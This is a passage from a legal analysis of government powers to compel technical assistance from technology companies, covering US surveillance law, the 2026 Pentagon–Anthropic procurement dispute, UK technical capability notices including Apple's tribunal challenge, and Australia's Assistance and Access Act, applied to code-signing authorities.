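Apple also argued that the order would violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by conscripting its engineers for weeks of work against the company's principles. The U.S. Attorney's Office answered that Apple was receiving plenty of process in court, and that no precedent recognised a right not to write source code. The government had the stronger argument. Courts rarely use due process to strike down the content of a business obligation, but they do use it to require notice and a chance to respond before the government penalises somebody, and that narrower right helped another company a decade later.

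### Orders that arrive in secret

Apple's fight was public because prosecutors chose to proceed openly. Other laws let the government demand help in secret. The Wiretap Act and the pen register law both require companies to assist with court-approved surveillance, and judges can forbid them to disclose the orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has similar provisions for spying and terrorism cases, which a special court hears in secret.

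Section 702 of FISA, as Congress renewed it in 2024, lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct a communications provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for surveillance of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules in advance, but not each directive. A provider can challenge a directive before that court, though not publicly. Yahoo resisted directives under an earlier version of the law, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008 and could not confirm its involvement until 2013.

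These laws require "assistance" without specifying whether that includes writing or signing new software. Most also protect the company by requiring that the assistance interfere as little as possible with its service. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit relied on this limit in a case about an in-car emergency system that the FBI had been using as a hidden microphone. Customers could not use the system while agents were listening, so the judges held that the order went too far. The ruling is less helpful to a company ordered to sign a malicious update that leaves a phone working normally.

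Secrecy also hides the precedents. In 2018 the government reportedly asked a federal judge in Fresno to hold Facebook in contempt for refusing to help wiretap voice calls on its Messenger app. The judge refused in a sealed ruling, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later failed to get his reasons published, so another company in Facebook's position cannot cite them.

The ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, a guide for developers, asks them to plan for such an order before one arrives. One of its imaginary examples is Arthur, a release manager for a free operating system. The FBI orders him to send one user an update that logs keystrokes, and a gag order makes him afraid to tell anybody. The guide advises developers to:

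- decide in advance who must know about an order, and whether more than one person should have to approve each update;
- find a lawyer early, and consult one even under a gag order;
- check that a judge has signed the order and that it covers what the agents are asking for;
- ask the agency to narrow the order, or challenge it in court;
- tell users publicly that the company's signature means that, as far as it knows, an update is not malicious.

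The last step is meant to strengthen the speech argument, because a forced signature would then make the company lie to its users. The ACLU also objects to signatures that work on only one phone. Prosecutors had presented that feature of Apple's system as a safeguard, but the ACLU says it makes targeted malware easier to deliver.

The guide says developers need not comply with requests for assistance that no judge has signed. This is sound advice about ordinary police requests, but a section 702 directive can bind a provider without a judge's signature.

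### What refusal cost Anthropic

A company may suffer for refusing even if the government cannot compel it. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, over contract terms. The dispute did not concern a signing key, but it is the clearest recent test of what the US government can do to a technology company that refuses its demands.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military was using Claude.

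On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other business.

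Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so no court has tested it. It came closest to compelled approval, since the government would have forced the company to supply its product on terms it had rejected. The Act's regulations would give a signer some defence, because they have long let suppliers reject orders for services they do not perform, or from buyers who will not accept their regular terms of sale. Whether a ban on certain uses counts as a term of sale is unsettled.

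Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed in early March. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its government work. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the damage, and the government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

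The two designations went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the president's and Hegseth's announcements and the designation under the first law were illegal retaliation for speech. The department had accepted the same usage limits for two years and had raised no supply chain concern until the disagreement became public. In its memo, the department blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the designation became final, the official who wrote that memo emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond.

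Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government, which is narrower than a right to refuse. She wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused silently. Lin rejected that claim on the evidence, but a signer that refused quietly, or under a gag order, would have much less evidence that officials were punishing its speech.

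Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the related case before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court reviewing the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

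That court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the designation, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Act or the Constitution, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

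In California, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch off Claude remotely and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Anyone who holds a signing key could do the same, because a signer's job is to issue updates that devices will trust. An official who distrusted a certifying authority could therefore describe its ordinary role as a security risk.

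On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In late November the petition was still pending and the September ruling stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act despite Anthropic's victory in California.

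## What can a UK technical capability notice require?

Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to build and maintain the means of helping with surveillance. Section 255 forbids the company to tell anyone about the notice. Section 253 was written to compel technical help, unlike the All Writs Act of 1789, which American prosecutors relied on against Apple.

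A tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026, over the government's objections, that Apple has received a technical capability notice, but it has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Most of what outsiders can know about the power therefore comes from the wording of the Act and its regulations.

### A notice creates a capability and a warrant uses it

A UK notice does not authorise any surveillance. As Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*, it obliges a company to have a capability ready, and the authorities need a warrant or another authorisation before they can use it on anyone. The process runs roughly like this:

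1. The Home Secretary decides that a company should have some capability, such as being able to decrypt its customers' backups, and consults the company.
2. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, approves the decision.
3. The company receives the notice and builds the capability within the time allowed.
4. Perhaps years later, an agency gets a warrant for a suspect's data and serves a copy on the company.
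5. The company uses the capability and hands over what the warrant covers.

A British company that receives a technical capability notice has to build its tool before there is a suspect and keep it ready for every later warrant, whereas the tool in Judge Pym's order was for one phone that the FBI already had.

A notice also limits an operator's grounds for not carrying out a warrant. Operators need not take steps that are not reasonably practicable, but if an operator has received a notice, the law judges what is practicable as if it had complied, according to the extract from the Act in GUARDINT, an archive of surveillance law. An operator that ignored a notice to build a decryption tool therefore can't argue that it has no way to decrypt the data.

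### Who can receive a notice, and what it can demand

The main provisions are in Part 9 of the Act. Ministers can give a notice to any "relevant operator", which means a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or somebody proposing to become one. Telecommunications operators include businesses whose services help people create, manage or store communications that may travel over a network. This definition is broad enough to include cloud storage such as Apple's iCloud.

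A notice can impose only obligations that ministers have already listed in regulations. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* contain separate lists for interception (obtaining the content of communications), communications data (such as who contacted whom, and when) and equipment interference (hacking into devices).

For interception, a notice can require a company to:

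- deliver what a warrant covers within one working day of receiving a copy, unless the notice allows longer;
- intercept the communications of up to 1 in 10,000 of a service's UK users at the same time, so that a service with 20 million UK users would need to handle 2,000 at once;
- remove encryption that the company applied, where this is reasonably practicable;
- develop, modify and test whatever systems it needs to do all this;
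- tell the Home Secretary in good time about planned changes to its services.

The duty to remove encryption applies only to protection "applied by or on behalf of" the company. It does not cover a file that a customer encrypts with her own software before uploading it. End-to-end encryption is harder to classify because the company's software does the encrypting, but it runs on the customer's phone and only the users' devices hold the keys.

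A company could argue that removing such protection is not reasonably practicable. The Home Secretary could answer that redesigning the service would make removal reasonably practicable, and the regulations let a notice require a company to modify its systems. Ministers must consider the feasibility and cost of removing encryption, but the Act does not exempt end-to-end encryption.

Under the regulations, another option is to let the agency with the warrant remove the encryption itself, for example by giving it a decryption key. That comes close to key handover, though the provision concerns keys that protect data, not keys that approve software.

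The 2018 Regulations do not apply to a company whose only telecommunications service is part of banking, insurance, investment or other financial services. The obligations on interception and equipment interference do not apply to a company that serves no more than 10,000 people and does not intend to serve more. The communications data obligations have no such threshold. A company that receives a notice is entitled to a contribution towards its costs. Ministers decide the amount, but the Act requires it to be more than zero.

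### Approval, review and enforcement

The Home Secretary can give a notice only if she considers it necessary to ensure that the company, or another operator, can help with warrants. She must also consider it proportionate, taking into account its benefits, the number of users, its feasibility, its cost and its other effects on the company.

The Judicial Commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on necessity and proportionality by the standards of judicial review. The commissioner asks whether she acted lawfully and rationally, which is an easier test to meet than persuading the commissioner to agree with her. The commissioner must also review the conclusions carefully enough to meet the Act's privacy duties. If a commissioner refuses to approve the notice, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior commissioner, to decide instead. The Home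 Secretary must consult the company, but section 254 gives the company no right to address the commissioner at this stage.

A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary for review. Until the review ends, it need not comply with the parts it has referred, but since 2024 it may not change its service in ways that would make it less able to assist. The Home Secretary must consult the Technical Advisory Board, which considers the technical demands and the expense. A Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. Both must let the company submit evidence. The Home Secretary then decides, but can confirm or vary the notice only with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval. In 2025 a minister laid draft regulations before Parliament to set time limits for these reviews.

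The last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance powers. A company that wins there or persuades ministers to back down may still receive another notice, because the Act allows the Home Secretary to revoke a notice and later give the same company a new one. An unrevoked notice lapses after two years unless ministers renew it or add requirements, and both need a commissioner's approval.

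The company and its staff must not reveal that a notice exists, or what it requires, without the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Secretary can ask the civil courts for an injunction to enforce this duty or the notice itself.

Ministers can also give notices to companies outside the UK, and can require them to do things, or not do them, anywhere in the world. But section 255 lets the Home Secretary sue a person outside the country only if the notice relates to interception or communications data. A foreign company that received a notice to help with equipment interference (hacking) would have a legal duty to obey, though the Home Secretary could not sue it under section 255 for refusing.

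### The dispute with Apple

iCloud stores customers' backups, photos and other files. By default Apple holds the encryption keys and can decrypt most of this data in response to a warrant. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys for most of the data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read it.

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including material stored by people outside Britain. *The Times* reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story. Later in February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK, but kept it everywhere else.

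Apple also took the Home Secretary to the tribunal. Her lawyers wanted to hide the names of the parties, the subject of the case and even that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), wrote that holding a hearing entirely in secret would have been "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April they made public that Apple was challenging the Home Secretary over her power to give notices, but they did not confirm or deny that she had given Apple one.

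Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had filed their own claim in March with two individuals. Privacy International's litigation page, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, records that in July 2025 the tribunal told the government to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple. The judges could then hear legal arguments in public as if those facts were true, without anyone confirming them. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's application to join the case.

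The US government objected that the notice threatened Americans' privacy, and on 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time covering only British users. Five days later the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple and the Home Office had agreed that the claim should not go ahead, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Keenan told the magazine that Apple may have thought it was unlikely to defeat an order limited to UK users.

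Apple nevertheless brought a second claim in July 2026. Before considering whether the notice was lawful, the judges had to decide how much of the case the public could hear. The Home Secretary argued that even admitting the notice's existence would damage national security. Her witness said ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" that it existed.

On 19 November Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected that argument in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) sets out their reasoning in detail. The Home Office said its investigation into the newspaper reports had found no government source, but it did not tell the tribunal how it had investigated. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

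The judges inferred that officials had briefed *The Times* and the *Financial Times* with authorisation. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the US administration. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

Keenan and Basri call this the first time that a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. It may be of little help to other companies, because the judges relied on leaks and on public statements by American officials. A less prominent company whose notice had never leaked would have no such evidence, and the non-disclosure duty would forbid it to create any.

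### What the tribunal has confirmed

The tribunal has confirmed that the Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges agreed with the government that publishing all the material would harm national security, and they will decide later which details they can release.

Apart from Gabbard's post, the claims that the first notice applied worldwide and the second more narrowly come from press reports and unnamed officials. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody has explained whether "British user" means a citizen, a resident or anyone inside the country. Reports also differ on the date of the second notice. The *Financial Times* put it in September 2025, whereas a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, put it in July.

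Court papers that Computer Weekly obtained in 2025 describe a notice that covers interception and several categories of iCloud data, and that requires Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable", a phrase that also appears in the 2018 Regulations. The papers are better evidence than an anonymous briefing, but the tribunal had told the parties to work from assumed facts, so they may record an assumption rather than the notice's actual terms.

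The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the judges can decide two of them entirely in public. These two concern whether the power covers interception outside the UK and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires.

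### The arguments over the power

After the November ruling, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a statement to Martin (2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson also said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, according to the statement, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The government believes that elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms, should make decisions about public safety.

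The word "maintain" is fair for ordinary iCloud accounts, which Apple can already decrypt. It doesn't fit accounts with Advanced Data Protection, because Apple can't read most of what they contain. Apple would have to regain the keys to those accounts, as the anoni.net community notes in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The comparison with a search warrant is also imperfect, because the police can search a suspect's house without making the builder leave a way into every other house, whereas a company under a notice has to design its service so that it can open any account.

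Apple argues that its customers need strong encryption because data breaches are increasing, and says it has never built a back door or master key and never will. Privacy International argues that any notice that weakens end-to-end encryption, even for only some users, creates weak points for hackers and encourages other states to make the same demand. Liberty (2026) stresses that the protected data includes bank details, health records and private conversations. Privacy International and Liberty also object to the system's secrecy.

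Secrecy seems harder to justify for a notice of this kind than for a single warrant. A suspect who learns of a warrant can destroy evidence or change phones. A notice concerns what a company can do for all its customers, and British customers could see when Advanced Data Protection disappeared. Technical officials at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that details of any such access scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened.

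The text of the Act seems to favour the government on whether a notice can regulate security, since section 253 expressly allows obligations relating to the security of telecommunications services and the removal of encryption. Apple can reply that those obligations exist to make help with warrants practicable, and that dictating which security products it may sell goes further. Apple's proportionality argument may be harder for the government to answer, because the notice reportedly affects everyone in the country who might want stronger protection, while the warrants it serves concern far fewer people.

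### Withdrawing the feature

Apple responded to the notice by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in Britain. This kept the feature intact elsewhere, and Apple could still say that it had never built a back door. But the withdrawal gave the Home Office much of what it reportedly wanted, because Apple can decrypt most of the data that new UK users store. Martin judges that Apple appears to have effectively complied. Withdrawal in Britain would not have satisfied a worldwide demand like the one the *Washington Post* described, because it did not open accounts in other countries.

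Existing users will have to switch the setting off themselves. Apple has said it will give them time to do so, but as of 19 November 2026 it had not set a deadline. Apple could in principle also get at their data by sending their devices altered software that releases the keys. It would have to sign that software, so a dispute about encrypted storage would become one about compelling Apple to approve code. Nothing public shows that the Home Office has asked for such software.

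Withdrawal would be much more damaging for a certifying authority than it was for Apple. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, which was optional, and British customers still have working iPhones. An authority that stopped signing for British devices would leave them without fixes to their proof checkers. If the chips also depended on expiring licences, as in Petrie and Aarne's design, they would eventually stop working.

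### Would a chip authority count as a relevant operator?

Whether a technical capability notice could cover code signing would depend on what else the signing authority does. A company like Apple, which approves firmware and also runs messaging and storage services, is already a telecommunications operator. The regulations on equipment interference do not limit the obligation to devices that carry the operator's own services, so such a company could not easily argue that a notice cannot cover its signing work.

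A body that only reviewed specifications, signed them on an isolated computer and gave the files to chip makers would have a good argument that it is not an operator, because it would offer no communications service and control no network.

It is unclear whether the Act would cover an authority that ran an online server for updates or licences. The Act defines a telecommunication system as one that exists to facilitate the transmission of communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy. "Communication" includes signals between things and signals "for the actuation or control of any apparatus", which closely describes a licence sent to keep a chip working. The authority could argue that the internet is the transmission system and that its server merely uses it, like any other computer. But the definition of a telecommunications service also covers helping people to manage communications,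 so a minister would have a serious argument that the authority is covered. No court appears to have decided the point for a body of this kind.

Even if the authority did count, the 10,000-person threshold might protect it. The regulations count people who receive a service, not devices. An authority for specialised AI chips might have only a few hundred corporate customers, while one whose signature every new phone needed would pass the threshold immediately. The threshold does not specify people in the UK, so customers elsewhere seem to count too.

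Section 253 now also allows a notice whose purpose is to give "another relevant operator" the capability to help. If the authority were an operator, ministers could order it to take steps that would let one of its customers, such as a cloud company using its chips, carry out warrants.

### Could a notice demand a signature?

The regulations do not mention signatures, but the equipment interference obligations come close to covering them. A notice can require an operator to maintain the capability for interference with equipment, and to develop or modify any systems needed for it. It can also require the operator to be able to send the agency "any data of a type specified" in the notice, if the interference requires that data.

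An intelligence agency might want a suspect's laptop to run a monitoring program that the laptop's chip rejects for failing the specification. A signed exception or a signed replacement for the specification would let the program run. Because a signature is data that the interference would require, on a plain reading ministers could order the authority to keep a process ready for producing such signatures, and the agency could then demand one with each warrant.

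Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* gives sending false security updates as an example of what notices under the Act could require. No public case confirms this, but it fits the wording of the regulations.

A signing key is data too, so the same words could be read to cover key handover. Ministers would find that harder to justify as proportionate, because the key holder could sign each item itself, while the key would let the state approve anything on every device. They would have similar difficulty justifying a weaker specification for all chips to reach a few suspects. But the first Apple notice reportedly applied to users worldwide, so breadth may not deter the Home Office.

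A technical capability notice is of little use for censorship because it has to support warrants and authorisations for obtaining information. Ministers could not properly use one to make an authority reject a messaging program or block a website. Section 252 of the Act creates a separate power, the national security notice, which can require any steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security. Ministers can give one only to a telecommunications operator in the UK, and its main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant.

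Being outside the UK may protect a chip authority more than the limits on what a notice can demand. A demand for a signature best fits the obligations on equipment interference, which section 255 does not let the Home Secretary enforce against a person outside the UK. An authority with no presence in the UK could therefore refuse without facing an injunction under that section. Ministers could try to get around this by presenting the signature as help with interception, because they can enforce interception obligations abroad. Apple's challenge on interception outside the UK may clarify in 2027 how far they can do that.

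## What can Australia's 2018 Act require, and what does its ban on systemic weaknesses stop?

Australia's Assistance and Access Act became law in December 2018. It lets officials demand technical help from companies, much as Britain's Home Secretary can. Unlike British law, it forbids officials to order a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its security. The ban's wording matters because a company that holds a signing key can rely on it.

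The 2018 Act put these powers in Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997. The Federal Register of Legislation (2025) publishes the text in force on 5 March 2025.

### One request and two notices

Part 15 creates three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary, while the two kinds of notice are binding.

| | Assistance request | Assistance notice | Capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
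| Who gives it | Head of ASIO, ASIS, ASD or an interception agency | Head of ASIO or an interception agency | Attorney-General, at the request of ASIO or an interception agency |
| Who else must approve | Nobody | Federal police commissioner, for state and territory agencies | Minister for Communications |
| What it can seek | Existing or new forms of help | Help the company can already give | Existing help, or building the ability to help |
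| Longest initial term | No fixed limit | 12 months | 12 months |

ASIO is the domestic security service, ASIS the foreign intelligence service and ASD the signals intelligence agency. The interception agencies are the federal, state and Northern Territory police, the national crime commission and several anti-corruption commissions.

Officials may use any of the three only if they consider the demand reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Police may use them only to enforce laws against offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and ASIO only to safeguard national security. Part 15 does not replace warrants, so police who use a notice to get help opening a phone would still need separate authority to search it.

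Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally allow the company at least 28 days to respond. The company can ask for the notice to be assessed by a security-cleared technical expert and a retired judge. They must give the greatest weight to whether the notice would break the ban on systemic weaknesses. The Attorney-General must consider their report but can give the notice against their advice.

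A notice can demand only certain "listed acts". Several of them could matter to a signer:

- removing electronic protection that the company itself applied;
- installing, testing or using software;
- helping an agency get access to a device or to software;
- helping to develop, modify or maintain a technology;
- providing technical information;
- concealing a covert operation, though not by making a false statement.

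The list doesn't mention signatures. But a phone that runs only signed software can't install an agency's tool without one, so an agency could plausibly treat signing as part of installing the software or giving access to the device. Requests can also ask for help that is not on the list.

A company must obey a notice as far as it is capable of doing so. The maximum civil penalty is 47,619 penalty units for most companies and 238 for an individual. The company maximum was about A$10 million in 2018, when a unit was worth A$210, and is about A$15.7 million at the A$330 value set in November 2024. A company ordered to act abroad has a defence if it proves that obeying would break the law there.

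The non-disclosure duty applies to voluntary requests as well as notices. It is a crime for a company or employee to reveal that one exists, or that none does, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. They may talk to a lawyer, use the information in legal proceedings and complain to the official watchdogs. A company can also publish how many of each type of request and notice it received over a period of at least six months, but not which agencies sent them.

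### What counts as a systemic weakness

A systemic weakness is one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into one or more "target technologies" connected with a particular person. A target technology can be a particular service, device, piece of software on that device, or update to that software, as long as the person uses it or is likely to. The authorities don't need to know who the person is.

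The ban protects only a "form of electronic protection", but the Act defines that to include authentication as well as encryption. A phone authenticates software when it checks for Apple's signature, so the ban should cover code signing too. It has four parts:

1. No request or notice may have the effect of making a company build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection.
2. None may prevent a company from fixing one.
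3. Building a "new decryption capability" counts as building a systemic weakness. So does anything that makes systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective.
4. A weakness aimed at one person is also forbidden if it would probably jeopardise the security of information that anyone else holds. The test is whether it creates a material risk that an unauthorised outsider could reach information that would otherwise be secure.

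An order that breaks these rules has no legal effect to that extent.

The Act does not define a "class of technology". The Department of Home Affairs' *Industry assistance under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 (Cth)*, a guide for agencies and companies, reads the phrase broadly and gives a single model of phone as an example. This reading helps companies because the ban covers more weaknesses when a class can be smaller, but a court could disagree with this guidance.

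### GovtOS for one phone

If Australian police had seized Farook's iPhone and wanted Apple to sign GovtOS to help unlock it, the signature alone would probably not create a systemic weakness. The weakness would lie in one update for one person's phone, and Apple's signature would stop the file from running on any other phone.

Apple could still argue, as it did in California, that GovtOS put other people at risk because it would be easy to adapt. Police would answer that a thief would also need Apple's signature. The statute's test also concerns only *unauthorised* third parties, so the prospect of many more lawful orders, which was central to Apple's California case, seems not to count.

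The ban on new decryption capabilities gives Apple a better argument, since Apple would have had to write GovtOS from scratch and this part of the ban has no exception for tools aimed at one person. A court would probably consider that GovtOS's whole purpose was to find the passcode that unlocks the data, even if police argued that it decrypts nothing and only makes guessing possible.

The limits on each type of notice also favour Apple at first. An assistance notice cannot be used to make a company capable of helping. A capability notice can, but not if the help would consist of removing electronic protection. Police might instead try to describe GovtOS as "facilitating access" to the phone, and no published judgment appears to have settled whether that would work.

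If Apple had already written GovtOS, perhaps voluntarily, police could argue that signing it for another phone was help Apple could already give. They would then need only an assistance notice, which involves neither ministers nor assessors. A company that has never built such a tool is therefore in a much stronger position than one that has.

### A tool that works on other phones

If Apple signed GovtOS without tying it to one phone's identifier, the same file would run on every phone of that model. On the department's reading, the weakness would affect a class of technology. Anyone who copied the file could use it on other people's phones, even if police promised to load it on only one and said they were introducing the weakness selectively. This danger to other people's phones is a clear example of the material risk the Act forbids.

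The ban should also stop agencies from demanding the signing key, because whoever held the key could approve software for every device that trusts it. The ban gives less protection to source code. The Act lists "providing technical information" among the kinds of help it covers, and the department's guide says an agency could ask about a company's systems in order to build its own tools. Australian police might therefore obtain some of what US prosecutors mentioned in footnote 9, without the signing key.

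### A new specification for every chip

The ban most clearly stops the kind of order that would make every proof-checking chip reject messaging programs that did not keep a copy of each message for the police. The certifying authority would have to sign a new specification for all the chips, so the change would affect a whole class and target nobody in particular. If the old specification guaranteed that only the sender and recipient could read a message, the new one would also make encryption less effective.

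An agency might instead ask for a specification with an exception for one suspect's chip. Every chip would carry the same specification, but only the suspect's would behave differently. A court could well treat the exception as a selective weakness, like a signature valid on only one phone. The agency would still have to show that nobody else could exploit the exception.

The ban on systemic weaknesses might not stop censorship. A specification that rejected any program able to display a banned book would leave everyone's encryption and authentication as strong as before, so it might not count as a "weakness". The agency would still have to connect the order to a serious offence or to national security, find a listed act that covered it, and show that it was proportionate. But the powers extend beyond surveillance. The department's guide says agencies would not need a warrant to compel a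 provider to remove illicit material from its platform.

### Fixing flaws and adding protection

The ban on blocking repairs helps signers because a repair normally reaches devices as a signed update. If ASIO were exploiting a flaw in every iPhone, it could not order Apple to hold back the patch. However, Part 15 does not require ASIO to tell Apple about the flaw. This part of the ban also covers only systemic weaknesses, so an agency could ask a company to leave a weakness in place if it affected only a suspect's phone.

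The department's annual report on these powers describes the rule more broadly than the Act does, saying that the government may not ask companies to refrain from "making their systems more secure". On that reading, Australia could not have stopped Apple from introducing Advanced Data Protection. But the Act mentions only "rectifying" a systemic weakness, so a company that wanted to add encryption to a service with no flaw would have to argue that the lack of encryption was itself a weakness.

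### How often agencies use the powers

That annual report, the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 and Part 15 of the Telecommunications* (2026), gives these figures for interception agencies:

| Year to 30 June | Assistance requests | Assistance notices | Capability notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

New South Wales police made 47 of the requests in the first year and 43 in the second. Of the 58 requests in 2024–25, 23 concerned homicide and related offences and 11 concerned illegal drugs. By comparison, the same report records 2,726 interception warrants for that year. The federal police gave both notices in 2023–24, and MLex's *Australia's federal police use decryption laws for first time, government reveals* (2025) reported that they were the force's first. Only a state police force had used the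 power before.

The counts leave out ASIO, ASIS and ASD, so they would miss any notice ASIO gave a company and any capability notice the Attorney-General gave on ASIO's behalf. The reporting rule also covers only capability notices "directed towards" making a company capable of helping an interception agency. Read literally, it would miss one that simply required immediate help.

The rule requires only totals and the kinds of offence to be reported. The public does not learn which companies received requests, what the agencies wanted, how many companies refused or what demands agencies dropped after talking to a company. The absence of capability notices is good evidence that the police have not been ordering companies to build new tools, but it is no evidence of whether ASIO has.

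### The criticisms and the government's replies

The vagueness of "systemic weakness" was an issue before the bill passed. At a hearing reported by the magazine CIO, the opposition politician Mark Dreyfus asked why the bill did not define the term. Hamish Hansford, a Home Affairs official, answered that it depended on a company's business structure and that a systemic weakness for Apple or Google "might not be for Microsoft". The head of ASD said the government was not asking for anything that would jeopardise other people's information. The final Act improved on the bill by including a definition and a rule close to the one the ASD head described. But it leaves "class" undefined, and engineers could disagree about how much risk is "material".

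Another complaint is that no judge approves a notice. Agency heads can also delegate the power to give assistance notices. In a state police force, the delegate can be as junior as a superintendent, though the federal police commissioner must still approve each notice. Government submissions to the 2020 review replied that the existing conditions and oversight worked well, that a notice only makes data accessible and readable, and that an agency needs a warrant to obtain the content. A company can challenge a notice in court after receiving it, and watchdogs can inspect how agencies use the powers.

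The warrant argument is reasonable if the agency wants messages from one account. It is weaker for signing, because the judge who issues the warrant decides whether police may search a suspect's phone and need not consider whether making the company sign a tool would endanger other phones. With an assistance notice, nobody outside the police or ASIO has to consider that risk beforehand.

Critics also doubt that requests are truly voluntary. In the department's own flowchart, if a company can help but doesn't want to, the agency checks that the legal tests are met and then issues an assistance notice. A company that refuses a request can therefore expect to be compelled. The law does require the agency to say that compliance is voluntary, and the guide suggests asking companies whether they would prefer a legal obligation, which some might want as protection against customers' complaints.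 The published figures of fifty-eight requests and no notices can't settle the matter, because they could mean that companies were happy to help or that they saw no point in refusing.

### The 2020 review and what followed

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews Australia's security laws, examined these complaints in *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*. The Attorney-General tabled it in Parliament on 9 July 2020, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. The Monitor concluded that the powers were mostly necessary but would be proportionate only if Parliament changed how officials approved notices.

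He recommended that:

- the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a body independent of the agencies, should approve both kinds of notice in place of agency heads and the Attorney-General;
- a retired judge should become Investigatory Powers Commissioner, with access to technical advice, to help the tribunal and monitor the powers;
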